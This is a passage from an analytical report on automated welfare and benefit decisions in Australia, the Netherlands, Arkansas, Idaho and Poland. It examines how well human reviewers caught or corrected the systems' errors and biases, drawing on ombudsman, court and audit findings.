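To address this gap, Holmes recommended that Services Australia identify tribunal decisions that raise significant legal issues and send them to senior officials, and that its lawyers be trained in how to treat them. She also recommended that the tribunal's successor publish important first-instance decisions on social security. Without publication, a recipient's lawyer had little chance of learning that someone else had already won the same argument.

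Internal legal advice was another check. In 2014, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received advice that averaging might not be lawful. The submission that Cabinet's spending committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

By January 2017, public criticism had led the Department of Human Services to pause the online system, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, was examining it. In April he found that it was operating consistently with the law, and the system then resumed. The Royal Commission later found that officials had given him a false account of why the 2014 advice no longer applied, and had deliberately withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the account was false. It also found that a more favourable legal advice from 2017 was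 wrong, and that the lawyer who wrote it had come under pressure. Unlike a departmental caseworker, the Ombudsman was independent of the department, but he too relied on what it told him.

The Royal Commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which reported in March 2026 after taking evidence from more than 40 witnesses. It found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct:

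- Mark Withnell, a general manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials of the Department of Social Services in 2015. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, he told two of them that the online system wouldn't involve averaging, although he knew and intended that it would be central.
- Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman during his 2017 investigation.

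It found no corrupt conduct by the other four, who included Scott Morrison, the social services minister in early 2015 and later prime minister. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because it considered the admissible evidence insufficient to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Its own findings require proof only on the balance of probabilities, and criminal courts can't use key admissions that the two made to it. It made no recommendations because the government had already implemented the Royal Commission's proposals on budget submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman.

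The investigation covered specific conduct in 2015, 2017 and 2018, not Robodebt as a whole. Still, both findings concern deception of people who could have challenged the rule itself. Robodebt is therefore a poor example of reviewers missing an error in front of them, because officials hid the error at the most important points.

After the government stopped using averaging as the sole basis for debts, it settled a class action in 2020 and reduced to zero every debt that relied even partly on averaging. It also promised to repay what it had collected through averaging. As in Michigan, the reversals don't show that every recipient had been paid correctly.

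### The jobseeker payment cancellations

The Targeted Compliance Framework, which began in 2018, penalises jobseekers who miss appointments, job searches or other compulsory tasks. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy. Private employment services providers help people find work and record the tasks they miss. Services Australia officers investigate the more serious cases and decide on penalties.

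When a jobseeker collects five demerits, Services Australia assesses whether they can meet their requirements. If it considers them capable, they enter the Penalty Zone. There, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs them one week's payment, and the second costs two. After the third, the payment stops, and they must wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required the decision-maker to impose the penalty if a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse for a persistent failure. Parliament then changed the wording from "must" to "may". According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), this meant that even if a jobseeker had no reasonable excuse, someone had to consider whether their circumstances made cancellation appropriate. The official notes to the bill include the example of a jobseeker who misses a morning appointment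 and turns up later that day.

The computer system didn't change. When an officer rejected a jobseeker's excuse and recorded the failure, the software immediately cancelled the payment. Officers didn't consider the wider question either. The law allows computers to make some social security decisions, and Australian courts haven't settled whether a person must exercise every discretion. But in these cases, neither a person nor a program had exercised the discretion at all.

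### How everyone missed it

DEWR told the Ombudsman that the amendment was supposed to reflect existing practice, so it had planned no changes. Its policy staff assumed that its lawyers understood the automated process, while the lawyers assumed that the policy staff understood the new wording. The lawyers said that they had never designed the wording to support automated decisions. Services Australia asked about the removal of "must" from the draft bill and described a meeting as "critically important". After that meeting, in April 2021, it accepted DEWR's assurance that nothing would change.

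Services Australia's quality checks didn't find the error. They tested whether decisions complied with legislation and policy, but the agency believed that the automatic cancellations did comply, so the Ombudsman thought the checks were unlikely to catch the problem. Checking more decisions wouldn't have helped, because the checkers would have compared each one with the same mistaken reading of the law.

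Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR received draft advice in March 2024 but let the cancellations continue until July 4. In the Ombudsman's view, DEWR had left jobseekers to bear the risk of its delay.

### How many people lost payments

The agencies made 985 unlawful cancellation decisions affecting 964 people between April 8, 2022 and July 4, 2024, according to a second report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), published in December. First Nations people made up 46% of those affected, compared with an average of 16% of people using the employment service. Almost a quarter of those who lost payments had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or a cognitive impairment. After the July pause, another 45 people lost payments through automated cancellations under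 a related provision, which DEWR didn't suspend until September.

Even a conscientious officer might have cancelled some of the payments that were cancelled unlawfully. DEWR reviewed the cases and offered compensation only where it judged that a lawful decision would have spared the jobseeker. By December 1, 2025, it had recommended compensation for 651 people, or about 68% of the 964. This is the closest figure to an error rate in the records, although it depends on DEWR's reconstruction of old decisions. It could be too low, because DEWR made no offer when a file had too little evidence of harm, unless the jobseeker supplied more.

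Human review in the programme did catch some errors. Over roughly the same period, Services Australia officers investigated 18,170 alleged failures by people in the Penalty Zone and overturned 27% of them (about 4,900) after speaking to the jobseeker. Medical conditions accounted for roughly a fifth of the reversals, and confusion about the requirement for another fifth, including people who had gone to the right appointment at the wrong time. In 7%, there had been no failure.

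So officers did override the providers' findings when the procedure required them to judge an excuse. They overlooked the jobseeker's wider circumstances because the procedure didn't require them to consider anything further once an excuse was rejected. The 27% doesn't measure how many bad findings they missed, but it makes general deference to the system an unlikely explanation for the unlawful cancellations.

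The Ombudsman watched recordings of interviews and found that the providers' background notes were often minimal and generic. The outcome depended mostly on whether the jobseeker could argue their own case and was willing to confide in a stranger. In separate assessments of whether people could meet their requirements, Services Australia found 51% not capable between July and September 2024, mainly because of information the jobseeker had only just disclosed. People who kept quiet about an illness or a family crisis would have been less likely to be found not capable.

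Objecting was even harder for people in the Penalty Zone because their payments stopped as soon as a provider reported a failure, whereas other jobseekers first had five business days to explain themselves. An officer might reverse the finding later, but by then the jobseeker had already gone without the payment. The Ombudsman recommended giving everyone the five days. He also criticised the standard cancellation letter, which gave no reasons specific to the person and put the right of review in small print.

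### What the government did

DEWR extended its pause in September 2024 to cancellations for failing to reconnect with the service, and in March 2025 to penalties for refusing or losing a job and to temporary payment cuts. In February 2025, Services Australia was still sending letters that warned jobseekers of a cancellation it could no longer impose.

A review by the consulting firm Deloitte, completed in June 2025, found wider faults. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, Deloitte could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound, and found that the system's logic did not match the policy or the intent of the law. InnovationAus' *Australia’s automated compliance tech a global outlier* reports that none of the four countries in Deloitte's comparison (New Zealand, Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden) relied on a high level of automation for this work.

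The number of affected people may also grow. The Commonwealth Ombudsman noted concerns about cancellations for failing to reconnect, and cited a Guardian article that put illegal cancellations at more than 300,000. His investigation didn't examine those cases, so that figure is less well established than the 964.

DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the Ombudsman's August report, and those in the December report that concerned it. By December 1, the government had repaid 604 people $872,963.80, or about $1,450 each. The Ombudsman called the compensation process unfair because people who wanted more than the missing payments had to make another claim and document losses from up to three years earlier. He also criticised DEWR for failing to issue the digital protections that Parliament had required in the same 2022 act. DEWR had deferred them after the Robodebt inquiry to keep them consistent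 with wider government rules on automated decisions.

In *An update on the Targeted Compliance Framework*, DEWR commits to removing automated decision-making where the law requires it and to revising its guidelines. It plans to direct compensation to the people most likely to have suffered a loss, after considering what was happening in their lives when their payments stopped. The 2022 amendment had required a similar inquiry before the 964 people's payments were cancelled.

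## Dutch childcare benefit and student grant fraud checks

From April 2013 to November 2019, the benefits office of the Dutch tax authority used a computer model to choose which childcare and rent benefit applications its staff should check. A member of staff always made the decision, whereas in Michigan and Australia a computer could issue a fraud finding or a demand for repayment without anyone acting on the case.

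Many decisions were still unjust. In the *toeslagenaffaire*, or childcare benefits scandal, the office falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) treats the model as a small but important part of it.

By contrast, staff at the student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to help them choose students for home visits, so their own choices could either correct a bias in the profile or add to it.

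### How the model picked applications

Dutch parents receive childcare benefit in advance and the benefits office works out the final amount later, so an early mistake can grow into a large debt. The risk classification model was supposed to catch such mistakes early. The finance ministry described it in a letter to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). Each month, before paying anyone, the office drew up draft decisions, and the model gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. The office sent the drafts with the highest scores to reviewers, and the number it sent depended on how many reviewers were free.

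The office had trained the model on applications that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. The more a new application resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. The model compared applications on several dozen indicators, including income, number of children, hours of care, debts to the office and the distance between home and daycare centre. For example, if the incorrect applications often involved a distance of more than 10 kilometres, a long distance would raise the score.

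One indicator was whether the applicant held Dutch citizenship. A person with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Lacking Dutch citizenship raised the score, but never enough on its own to get an application selected. The office included the indicator partly because a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits in their names, and partly because staff believed that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes.

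In its 2021 letter, the ministry said that nationality was no longer in the model by spring 2019. Five months after that letter, Ministerie van Financiën (2022) reported that a second indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, could also be linked to nationality. The office used the number's age to tell how long someone had been in the country.

Between 2014 and 2019, reviewers handled the cases of about 79,000 people the model had selected. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented. The ministry attributed part of the pattern to demography, since people on low incomes receive the highest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

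### What the reviewers saw and did

Reviewers received the application and the data the office held, but were not told the risk score or why the application had been selected. Amnesty International objects that the reviewers were therefore using a black box.

Hiding the score has some merit, because a reviewer who never sees 0.95 can't defer to it. Hiding the reason for the score is harder to defend, because a reviewer who knew that the distance to the daycare centre had raised it could have asked the parent one question about that. Instead, reviewers checked the application against the legal conditions and wrote to request documents if something seemed wrong. New applicants could wait months for their first payment, while people already receiving benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. In 2021, the office piloted a replacement on 500 rent benefit applications that gave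 both the reviewer and the applicant the reason a case was selected.

Reviewers often overrode the model's suspicions. The benefits office's own study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), counts almost 93,000 applications that the model selected. Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of them and left the amount unchanged or raised it in the rest. These overrides don't establish that the cuts were right. The finance ministry admitted that the office had wrongly cut benefits when applicants did not send documents, or when the office itself failed to record them properly.

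For the same study, employees who had never reviewed the model's selections went through 2,400 files, half selected by the model and half from other checks. Two outside professors oversaw the work. The table gives the childcare results. The comparison group came from a check on parents with high benefits, whom the office also considered risky.

| Childcare files | Selected by the model | High-benefit check |
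|---|---|---|
| Office wrote for information | 448 of 600 (75%) | 499 of 600 (83%) |
| No reply, or an incomplete one | 221 of 448 (49%) | 197 of 499 (39%) |
| Reminder sent to these people | 71 of 221 (32%) | 14 of 197 (7%) |
| Telephone contact | 96 of 600 (16%) | 77 of 600 (13%) |
| Objections or review requests granted | 46 of 67 (69%) | 51 of 81 (63%) |
| Later recognised as victims of the scandal | 146 of 500 (29%) | 145 of 500 (29%) |

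The study sampled equal numbers of files for each outcome, such as a stopped or an increased benefit, so its percentages don't describe all applications. But they do show that staff could stop a benefit after little contact with the parent. In 100 of the sampled cases, the model had picked the parent and staff had then stopped the childcare benefit. Of these parents, 92 had received a letter asking for information. 88 of them gave no complete reply, and only 6 of those 88 got a reminder, although the law required one before the office could stop a payment. People handled these files, but they treated silence as proof, as Michigan's computer had.

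The office reported no sign of harsher treatment after selection by the model. This conclusion seems right but limited, because it compares one strict check with another, and the comparison group for rent benefit turned out to be unsuitable. The employees recorded what reviewers had done without judging whether it was right, so the study provides no error rate.

The last row of the table excludes the files that the office had sampled because the parent was a recognised victim. Among the remaining parents with similar outcomes, those the model had picked were no more likely to be recognised as victims than those who had come under review another way. For these parents, how the office reviewed a case seems to have mattered more than how it had picked the case.

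The 93,000 applications led to only 3,700 objections and 334 court appeals, so the success rate of objections in the sample isn't the error rate for all decisions.

### How a finding returned to the model

When a reviewer judged an application incorrect, her finding could become a training example for the next version of the model. That version then gave more weight to whatever distinguished the application from correct ones, and more applications like it went to reviewers.

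This helps if the reviewer is right. Suppose, though, that reviewers examine 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 100 in each group really are incorrect. In the first group, 5% of the people with a correct application fail to send the requested documents. In the second, where more people struggle with official Dutch, 20% fail. If reviewers record every missing document as an incorrect application, they will report 145 incorrect applications in the first group and 280 in the second. A model trained on these findings will treat the second group as nearly twice as risky, although both groups made equally many mistakes. (All these figures are invented.)

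The office also had reviewers judge some randomly chosen applications, which guards against training the model only on people already under suspicion. This doesn't fix the problem in the example, because reviewers would record missing documents the same way in the random cases.

Reviewers' feedback apparently helped applicants without Dutch nationality. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the citizenship indicator lost influence as reviewers found more correct applications from this group. The office dropped it from the childcare model in October 2018 because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. Reviewers' findings can therefore weaken a model's bias as well as strengthen it. It is unclear whether they strengthened other indicators, such as low income, and the office considers it impossible to reconstruct whether the model had selected people correctly.

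Reviewers could also mark someone for "deviating treatment", which sent every later application or change to manual review. They did this for 91 of the 100 sampled parents whose childcare benefit they had stopped after the model's selection, compared with 51 of 100 in the high-benefit check. The instructions didn't make clear when to use the mark. It seldom led to new requests for evidence, but it could keep a person under suspicion even if the model wasn't retrained.

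### What the model did not cause

Much of the harm came from the rule that reviewers applied. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves. Amnesty International explains that a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's share, was enough for the office to reclaim everything and stop future payments. A parent who received €10,000 and paid €900 of a €1,000 contribution could therefore face a debt of €10,000 over a €100 shortfall. (The amounts are invented.)

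A careful reviewer would also have found the €100 shortfall. Under the strict reading of the law, she would then have reclaimed the €10,000, even if she had known exactly why the model selected the case. Courts upheld that reading, so parents who appealed faced the same rule. Amnesty International cites, among other cases, a 2017 ruling by the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes.

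A second rule made the debts harder to repay. The office assumed intent or gross negligence, without checking, when someone it had labelled a fraudster owed more than €3,000 or had received more than €10,000 in a year. Those parents could not repay in instalments. Of the applications the model selected, 3,085 of 26,054 childcare cases led to the label, compared with 612 of 66,828 rent cases. The benefits office suggests that the debt threshold may explain the difference. The tax authority also had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of its fraud detection.

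The office also investigated whole groups of parents, often because it suspected their daycare provider or childminding agency of organised fraud. Staff began these investigations after reports of fraud and selected people by searching the databases. In one case, a report about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led the office to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality.

In December 2021 the Ministerie van Financiën told parliament that the office hadn't used the model in the group investigations. It corrected this in April 2022, saying that a screening team that helped decide whether to open such investigations had received risk scores. Scores were also used in joint projects with other agencies and in investigations connected with terrorist financing. The accounting firm PwC found in 2023 that using scores in the joint projects had not directly led to cuts or stopped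 payments.

### What the regulator and parliament found

In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) published *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, which identifies three unlawful uses of nationality data. The benefits office kept the second nationality of Dutch applicants, used citizenship as an indicator in the model, and used nationality to look for organised fraud. The authority classed the last two as discriminatory, and in 2021 it fined the finance minister. It was ruling on the use of personal data, so it did not examine how many of the reviewers' decisions were wrong.

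It did, however, find that reviewers looked at an applicant's nationality in the office's computer system, because a foreigner's right to benefit depends on lawful residence. The benefits office's 2024 study found no reference to nationality in any of the 2,400 files and concluded that it had played no part in the reviews. That conclusion is too strong, because the files contain only what reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer influenced by a nationality on her screen would be unlikely to record it.

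A parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy reported in February 2024. According to the benefits office, the inquiry found that the model had inadequate technical foundations, lacked statistically relevant indicators and did not correct for bias. It also found violations of the rights to equal treatment and privacy, and criticised the spread of unlawfully processed data and scores. In its view, the model had led to unequal treatment and stigma. The inquiry also observed that officials had confused the risk of a mistake with the risk of fraud. A reviewer can confirm a mistake from a missing payment, but needs evidence of intent to confirm fraud.

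### DUO's home visits

DUO pays a grant to students who live away from their parents, and it checks whether they live at the address they gave. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) describes how a fixed set of rules gave each student a score between 0 and 180, based on three variables, including type of education and distance from the parents' address. Vocational students scored higher than students at universities of applied sciences, who scored higher than those at research universities. DUO employees then selected students for home visits by hand.

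In 2023, journalists asked lawyers about the students they were defending against accusations of misusing the grant. Of the 376 students, 367 (97.6%) had a migration background, according to Algorithm Audit, an organisation that DUO then commissioned to look for bias. The figure was alarming, but it covered only students those lawyers represented. DUO switched off the profile in June 2023.

PwC also investigated the checks, in *Onderzoek Misbruik Uitwonendenbeurs*. The education minister concluded from its work that the process had involved indirect discrimination, meaning that apparently neutral criteria had disadvantaged a group. In a letter, the education ministry repeated that finding and mentioned the government's apology of March 1 (Ministerie van OCW, 2024). The early work relied on surnames and estimates because hard data on students' origins were missing.

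Distance, one of the profile's criteria, had a consistent, statistically significant relationship with misuse of the grant. Type of education, another criterion, was too weakly related to misuse to justify the higher scores that vocational students had received.

Experiments can show whether reviewers correct discriminatory advice by varying the advice and keeping the case the same. With DUO's records, the nearest substitute for checking whether the employees who chose the visits corrected the profile's disparity is to compare students whom the profile had scored alike. Suppose two groups have 1,000 students each, and the profile rates 400 in the first and 200 in the second as high-risk. If employees visit half of the high-risk students and 5% of the others in both groups, they make 230 visits to the first group and 140 to the second, neither adding to the profile's disparity nor reducing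 it. If they instead visit 10% of the low-risk students in the first group but still 5% in the second, visits to the first group rise to 260, and the employees' choices account for the extra 30.

In May 2024, Statistics Netherlands supplied group figures on students' origins for five years between 2014 and 2022, which made such a comparison possible with real data. Algorithm Audit used the figures to analyse successive steps of the process. A student counted as having a non-European migration background if the student or at least one parent was born outside Europe. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) reports that inspectors visited these students more often than others even when the profile had rated them low-risk.

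This is evidence that staff selection increased the disparity. The education ministry (Ministerie van OCW) read the new figures similarly. In *Overleg CBS-onderzoek in vervolg op de CUB* (2024), its officials noted that the bias appeared stronger than PwC's work had suggested, although the two methods weren't directly comparable. In a second note, *Beantwoording Kamervragen van het lid Soepboer*, the ministry added that the bias appeared to extend to the home-visit stage.

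The figures don't prove that employees deliberately picked students by origin. Employees also selected students registered within two kilometres of their parents more often than the scores would predict, probably because they applied separate criteria to them. If students with a migration background more often lived close to their parents, these criteria could explain some of the extra visits.

A parliamentary motion by Beckerman and another member alleges that DUO employees' choices could have created a discriminatory feedback loop. DUO's score came from fixed rules, so a finding of misuse couldn't change it automatically, as it could in the benefits office's model. A loop would have had to run through people, for instance if employees found misuse where they looked and therefore kept looking there. Amnesty International (2024) classes the profiling as discrimination by both race and socio-economic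 status.

The education minister later announced that he intended to reverse DUO's decisions and compensate the students. He argued that they would otherwise have to go to court to obtain their rights. He acknowledged that people who had deliberately misused the grant would also benefit, so the number of people compensated doesn't show how many decisions were wrong. In December 2024 the benefits office was still considering whether to compensate people for the use of its model, and was watching what happened at DUO.

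### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam gave outsiders a working copy of its model, which the benefits office could not do. Between 2017 and 2021, the city ranked its welfare recipients by risk score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code through public records requests, and the city also accidentally disclosed the training data. The journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone to a man in one and to a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. Any difference in a person's score could then come only from gender. They repeated this for other characteristics and found higher scores for women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch, among others.

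The city's own evaluation had found the model only 50% more accurate than random selection. Human judgement had also shaped the scores, because the model learned from the results of earlier investigations and its 315 inputs included caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The journalists couldn't tell from testing the model whether investigators later corrected its bias. They would have needed to know how often investigators found violations in each group, and the city withheld those data on privacy grounds.

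## Home-care hours in Arkansas and Idaho, and jobseeker profiles in Poland

Dutch reviewers could depart from the benefits office's model, and often did. In Arkansas, nurses interviewed disabled people about their needs, but from 2016 an algorithm set the weekly hours of care. Idaho set care budgets with a formula and abolished a step in which staff had reconsidered the results. Counsellors at Polish job centres could change the category that a computer gave an unemployed person, and did so in 0.58% of cases. Decisions can look much the same when reviewers lack the power to override as when they rarely use it, but the two problems need different remedies.

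### Arkansas moves the decision from nurses to an algorithm

ARChoices pays for help with tasks such as dressing and bathing so that elderly and disabled people can live at home. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to *Seven Individuals with Disabilities Continue the Legal Fight* (2017), a press release from the recipients' lawyers at Legal Aid of Arkansas, ARChoices served around 8,000 people, and nursing homes would have cost the state up to six times more.

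Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to set home-care hours. According to *Court Ordered Information*, the state's account, the Arkansas Department of Human Services introduced an assessment called ArPath in 2013, but only to decide who was eligible. In January 2016, the department merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began to calculate hours from the assessment, using a method called Resource Utilization Groups. The federal agency that supervises Medicaid had approved ARChoices on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

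A method of this kind sorts people into groups by their recorded needs and assigns each group an amount of care. Suppose one group gets 20 hours a week and the next gets 32 (invented figures). A woman whose answers fall just short of the second group gets 20. Her nurse, having seen how long it takes to lift her out of bed, may think she needs 28. Before 2016 the nurse could have acted on that view, but afterwards she could affect the hours only through the answers she recorded. One attraction of the new method was consistency, since two nurses using their own judgement might give the same patient different hours.

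It is uncertain how much care people lost. The plaintiffs in the main lawsuit alleged an average cut of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), a summary of the state Supreme Court's opinion. A cut of that size would reduce 40 hours a week to about 23. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts* describes around 100 people who sought its help within a year. Most had been receiving at least 40 hours and lost between 20% and 60% of those hours. People who lost the most were the most likely to look for a lawyer, and some other recipients gained hours. The department had released no figures on who gained and who lost.

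The algorithm was 16 pages long. According to the same explainer, the director of the state's division for elderly and disabled adults and his senior staff testified that they didn't understand it. If so, even a nurse with the power to override it would have struggled to tell whether a patient's condition or a fault in the code had reduced her hours.

### What the Arkansas courts decided

In the first challenge, federal judge D. P. Marshall ruled in 2016 that the department had not given recipients adequate notice that it was changing how it determined hours (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts*, 2016). The case concerned cuts to the hours of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old with Alzheimer's disease.

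In January 2017, seven recipients sued in state court, arguing that the department had broken the state's rulemaking law by adopting the algorithm without proper public input. The court temporarily stopped the department from cutting their hours, and in November the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order. It agreed that the plaintiffs faced irreparable harm and were likely to win, and it ruled that they didn't have to go through the department's own appeals first.

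On May 14, 2018, Judge Wendell Griffen found that the department had failed to give adequate public notice before adopting the rules. He barred it from using the algorithm until it had adopted them properly, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). Legislators approved an emergency rule for the department that same week. The court blocked that rule too and held the department in contempt.

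In 2019, the Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the emergency rule had not violated the express terms of Griffen's order (Justia, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, 2019). Justice Kemp thought the department had circumvented the order by going to the legislature, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette. The department had meanwhile adopted a new rule properly, so Griffen's court dissolved the injunction and the Supreme Court dismissed the department's remaining appeal as moot (Justia summarises that ruling separately).

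The state lost because of how it had adopted the algorithm. The courts did not decide whether the algorithm calculated hours accurately or whether nurses should have the final say, so the state could comply without giving nurses back any power. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes, found that success against AI systems was often partial or reversible. Public consultation could still have been useful, because nurses and recipients could have objected to the loss of discretion before anyone lost care.

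### How Idaho's formula set a care budget

Idaho's programme pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities who would otherwise qualify for a place in an institution. About 3,600 people took part. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a class action on their behalf, the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes how the state set their annual budgets.

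An assessor working for a state contractor visited each participant, usually spoke to a guardian or relative, and examined medical records. She ticked boxes on a form of about six pages and entered the results into a computer. For help using the toilet, for instance, she could choose "independent", "supervision", "assistance" or "total support". The software then calculated what Medicaid would pay towards that need.

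The software started with a fixed sum and raised or lowered it according to the assessor's entries. For one plaintiff, K.C., the starting sum in 2011–12 was $24,476.75. Her age lowered it by $3,190.68 and her living situation raised it by $8,881.87, bringing it to $30,167.94 before the software applied the remaining entries. The software then exported the budget directly into a letter to the participant.

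Several people could look at the case after that, but their powers were narrow:

- A care manager approved or refused the participant's plan of services, which had to fit within the budget.
- A hearing officer could uphold the care manager's decision or send it back, but could not change a budget or approve a service that the care manager had rejected.
- A programme manager could raise a budget in an "informal review", but only if the participant's health and safety required it.

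For example, a care manager might know that someone needed more help with eating and still have to refuse a plan that paid for it.

### What the court found in Idaho

The state had built the formula from 3,512 participants' records for 2009 and 2010. It discarded about 1,300 because they were clearly wrong. Many of the others had identification numbers that matched nobody, incomplete payments or unbelievable entries, such as a budget of $24 million for one person. The software could use only 733 records. The court called this a loss of 66% of the original sample, apparently counting only the records left after the first discard. The loss from all 3,512 records was 79%.

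The state replied that 733 records were still enough for a statistically significant result. This is less convincing because the missing records were not a random selection. One region was substantially under-represented, which the state's own analyst attributed to a change in how the region kept its records. A formula built from such data may fit people in that region badly, no matter how many records remain.

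A programme manager estimated that the formula gave about 15% of the 3,600 participants, or about 540 people, a budget that might need to be higher. The state's analyst estimated that up to 10%, or 360 people, had inadequate budgets. The state had never checked how many budgets were too low. It also hadn't recalculated the formula every year, although it knew it should, and it stopped plans to test it on legal advice after the litigation began.

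Before the state abolished reconsideration, staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. That rate covers only reconsidered budgets, so it doesn't contradict the estimates of 10% to 15%. If a hypothetical 500 of the 3,600 participants had asked for reconsideration, staff would have raised 310 budgets, or about 9% of the total. Some increases may not have corrected an error, but staff often changed the formula's result when they had the power to do so.

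Participants then had to rely on appeals. Neither the legislature nor the department had defined "health and safety", so the programme manager used her own judgement. The department told participants when it had refused them a higher budget, but not why. Of the participants, 859 had no guardian and didn't live with a close relative. Penny Klossner, who coordinated services for participants, testified that almost none of her clients could have filled in a hearing request without a lot of help.

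Even people with help could not get full access to a crucial piece of evidence, the booklet in which assessors scored participants' abilities and behaviour. A difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants could look at parts of the booklet but not copy them, and the department refused to allow the booklet at hearings, citing the publisher's concerns about copyright and confidentiality. A hearing officer therefore had little chance of finding a mistake in the scores.

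Access to such evidence seems to matter in other disputes. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) found that the people affected by algorithms won 1 of the 11 resolved cases in which they never obtained evidence about the system, and 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access. He cautions that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't show how many more people would win with the evidence.

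Many participants' budgets fell after the state changed the formula's weights, variables and starting sum in July 2011, and participants also had trouble finding out why. The complaint alleged cuts of up to 42%, Courthouse News reported. The letters gave the new amounts without explaining the reductions, according to Midpage's *K.W. ex rel. D* (2015), a summary of the appeal court's ruling. The district court restored the earlier budgets while the case continued and rejected three drafts of a new letter. The third would have let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" an improvement in someone's abilities without explaining how.

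In March 2016, Chief Judge B. Lynn Winmill held that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived participants of their property and violated due process. He gave the state 90 days to submit plans to improve and regularly test the formula, define "health and safety", and let participants use the relevant parts of the booklet in an appeal. The state also had to make sure every participant had a competent helper before confirming a cut. He did not order the state to bring back reconsideration.

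This ruling went further than the final Arkansas one because it addressed the formula itself as well as the procedure around it. But it didn't end the dispute over secrecy. Idaho later considered a new assessment whose publisher forbids Medicaid recipients to see the manual (ACLU of Idaho, *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program*, 2023). A federal magistrate judge ruled that the state must disclose the manual to people who request it in budget appeals or find another vendor (Lutz, *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit*, 2023).

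### Poland's three profiles

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people by their "employment potential". Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* describes a questionnaire of 24 questions. The software filled in eight answers from existing records, including age, sex, education and disability, and counsellors filled in the rest after an interview. Each answer earned between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch. The software combined the points into two scores, "distance from labour market" and "job readiness", and used these to assign each person one of three profiles.

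| Profile | Employment potential | Share of unemployed people | Help available |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Highest | 2% | Limited, but included a subsidy for starting a business |
| Second | Average | 65% | The widest range |
| Third | Lowest | 33% | None of the regular programmes |

The shares come from Niklas's *Profiling the unemployed*. Job centres could refer people in the third profile to optional schemes or outside contractors, but few centres offered either, so most of these people got no support. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in this group. The digital-rights organisation Panoptykon argued in a 2015 study that the criteria led to discrimination, according to its *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2016).

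Jobseekers could not appeal against their profiles, and some didn't know they had one. The labour ministry refused to disclose the algorithm until a court ruled against it in 2016. It also advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its fixed answers from the people they interviewed, in case anyone tried to outsmart the system. A jobseeker might therefore hear an open question about improving their chances of work and not think to mention that they could work shifts, even though this was one of the fixed answers.

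Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014, and in 2015 most took no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds a question. Each counsellor was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people in 2014.

### Why counsellors rarely changed a profile

Counsellors changed the jobseeker's profile in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry figures cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska. But 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once, which means many knew they had the option.

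A counsellor who changed the computer's profile had to spend time typing a justification. The ministry could inspect the change, and the software displayed a warning, highlighted in green, that it recorded all changes. Accepting the profile required no justification, so it was clearly the easier choice for a counsellor with a queue outside the door.

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it. Automation bias is therefore an incomplete explanation. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 article on the same system, likewise attributes counsellors' behaviour to policy, organisational, professional and technological factors, whereas earlier research focused on people's cognitive limits.

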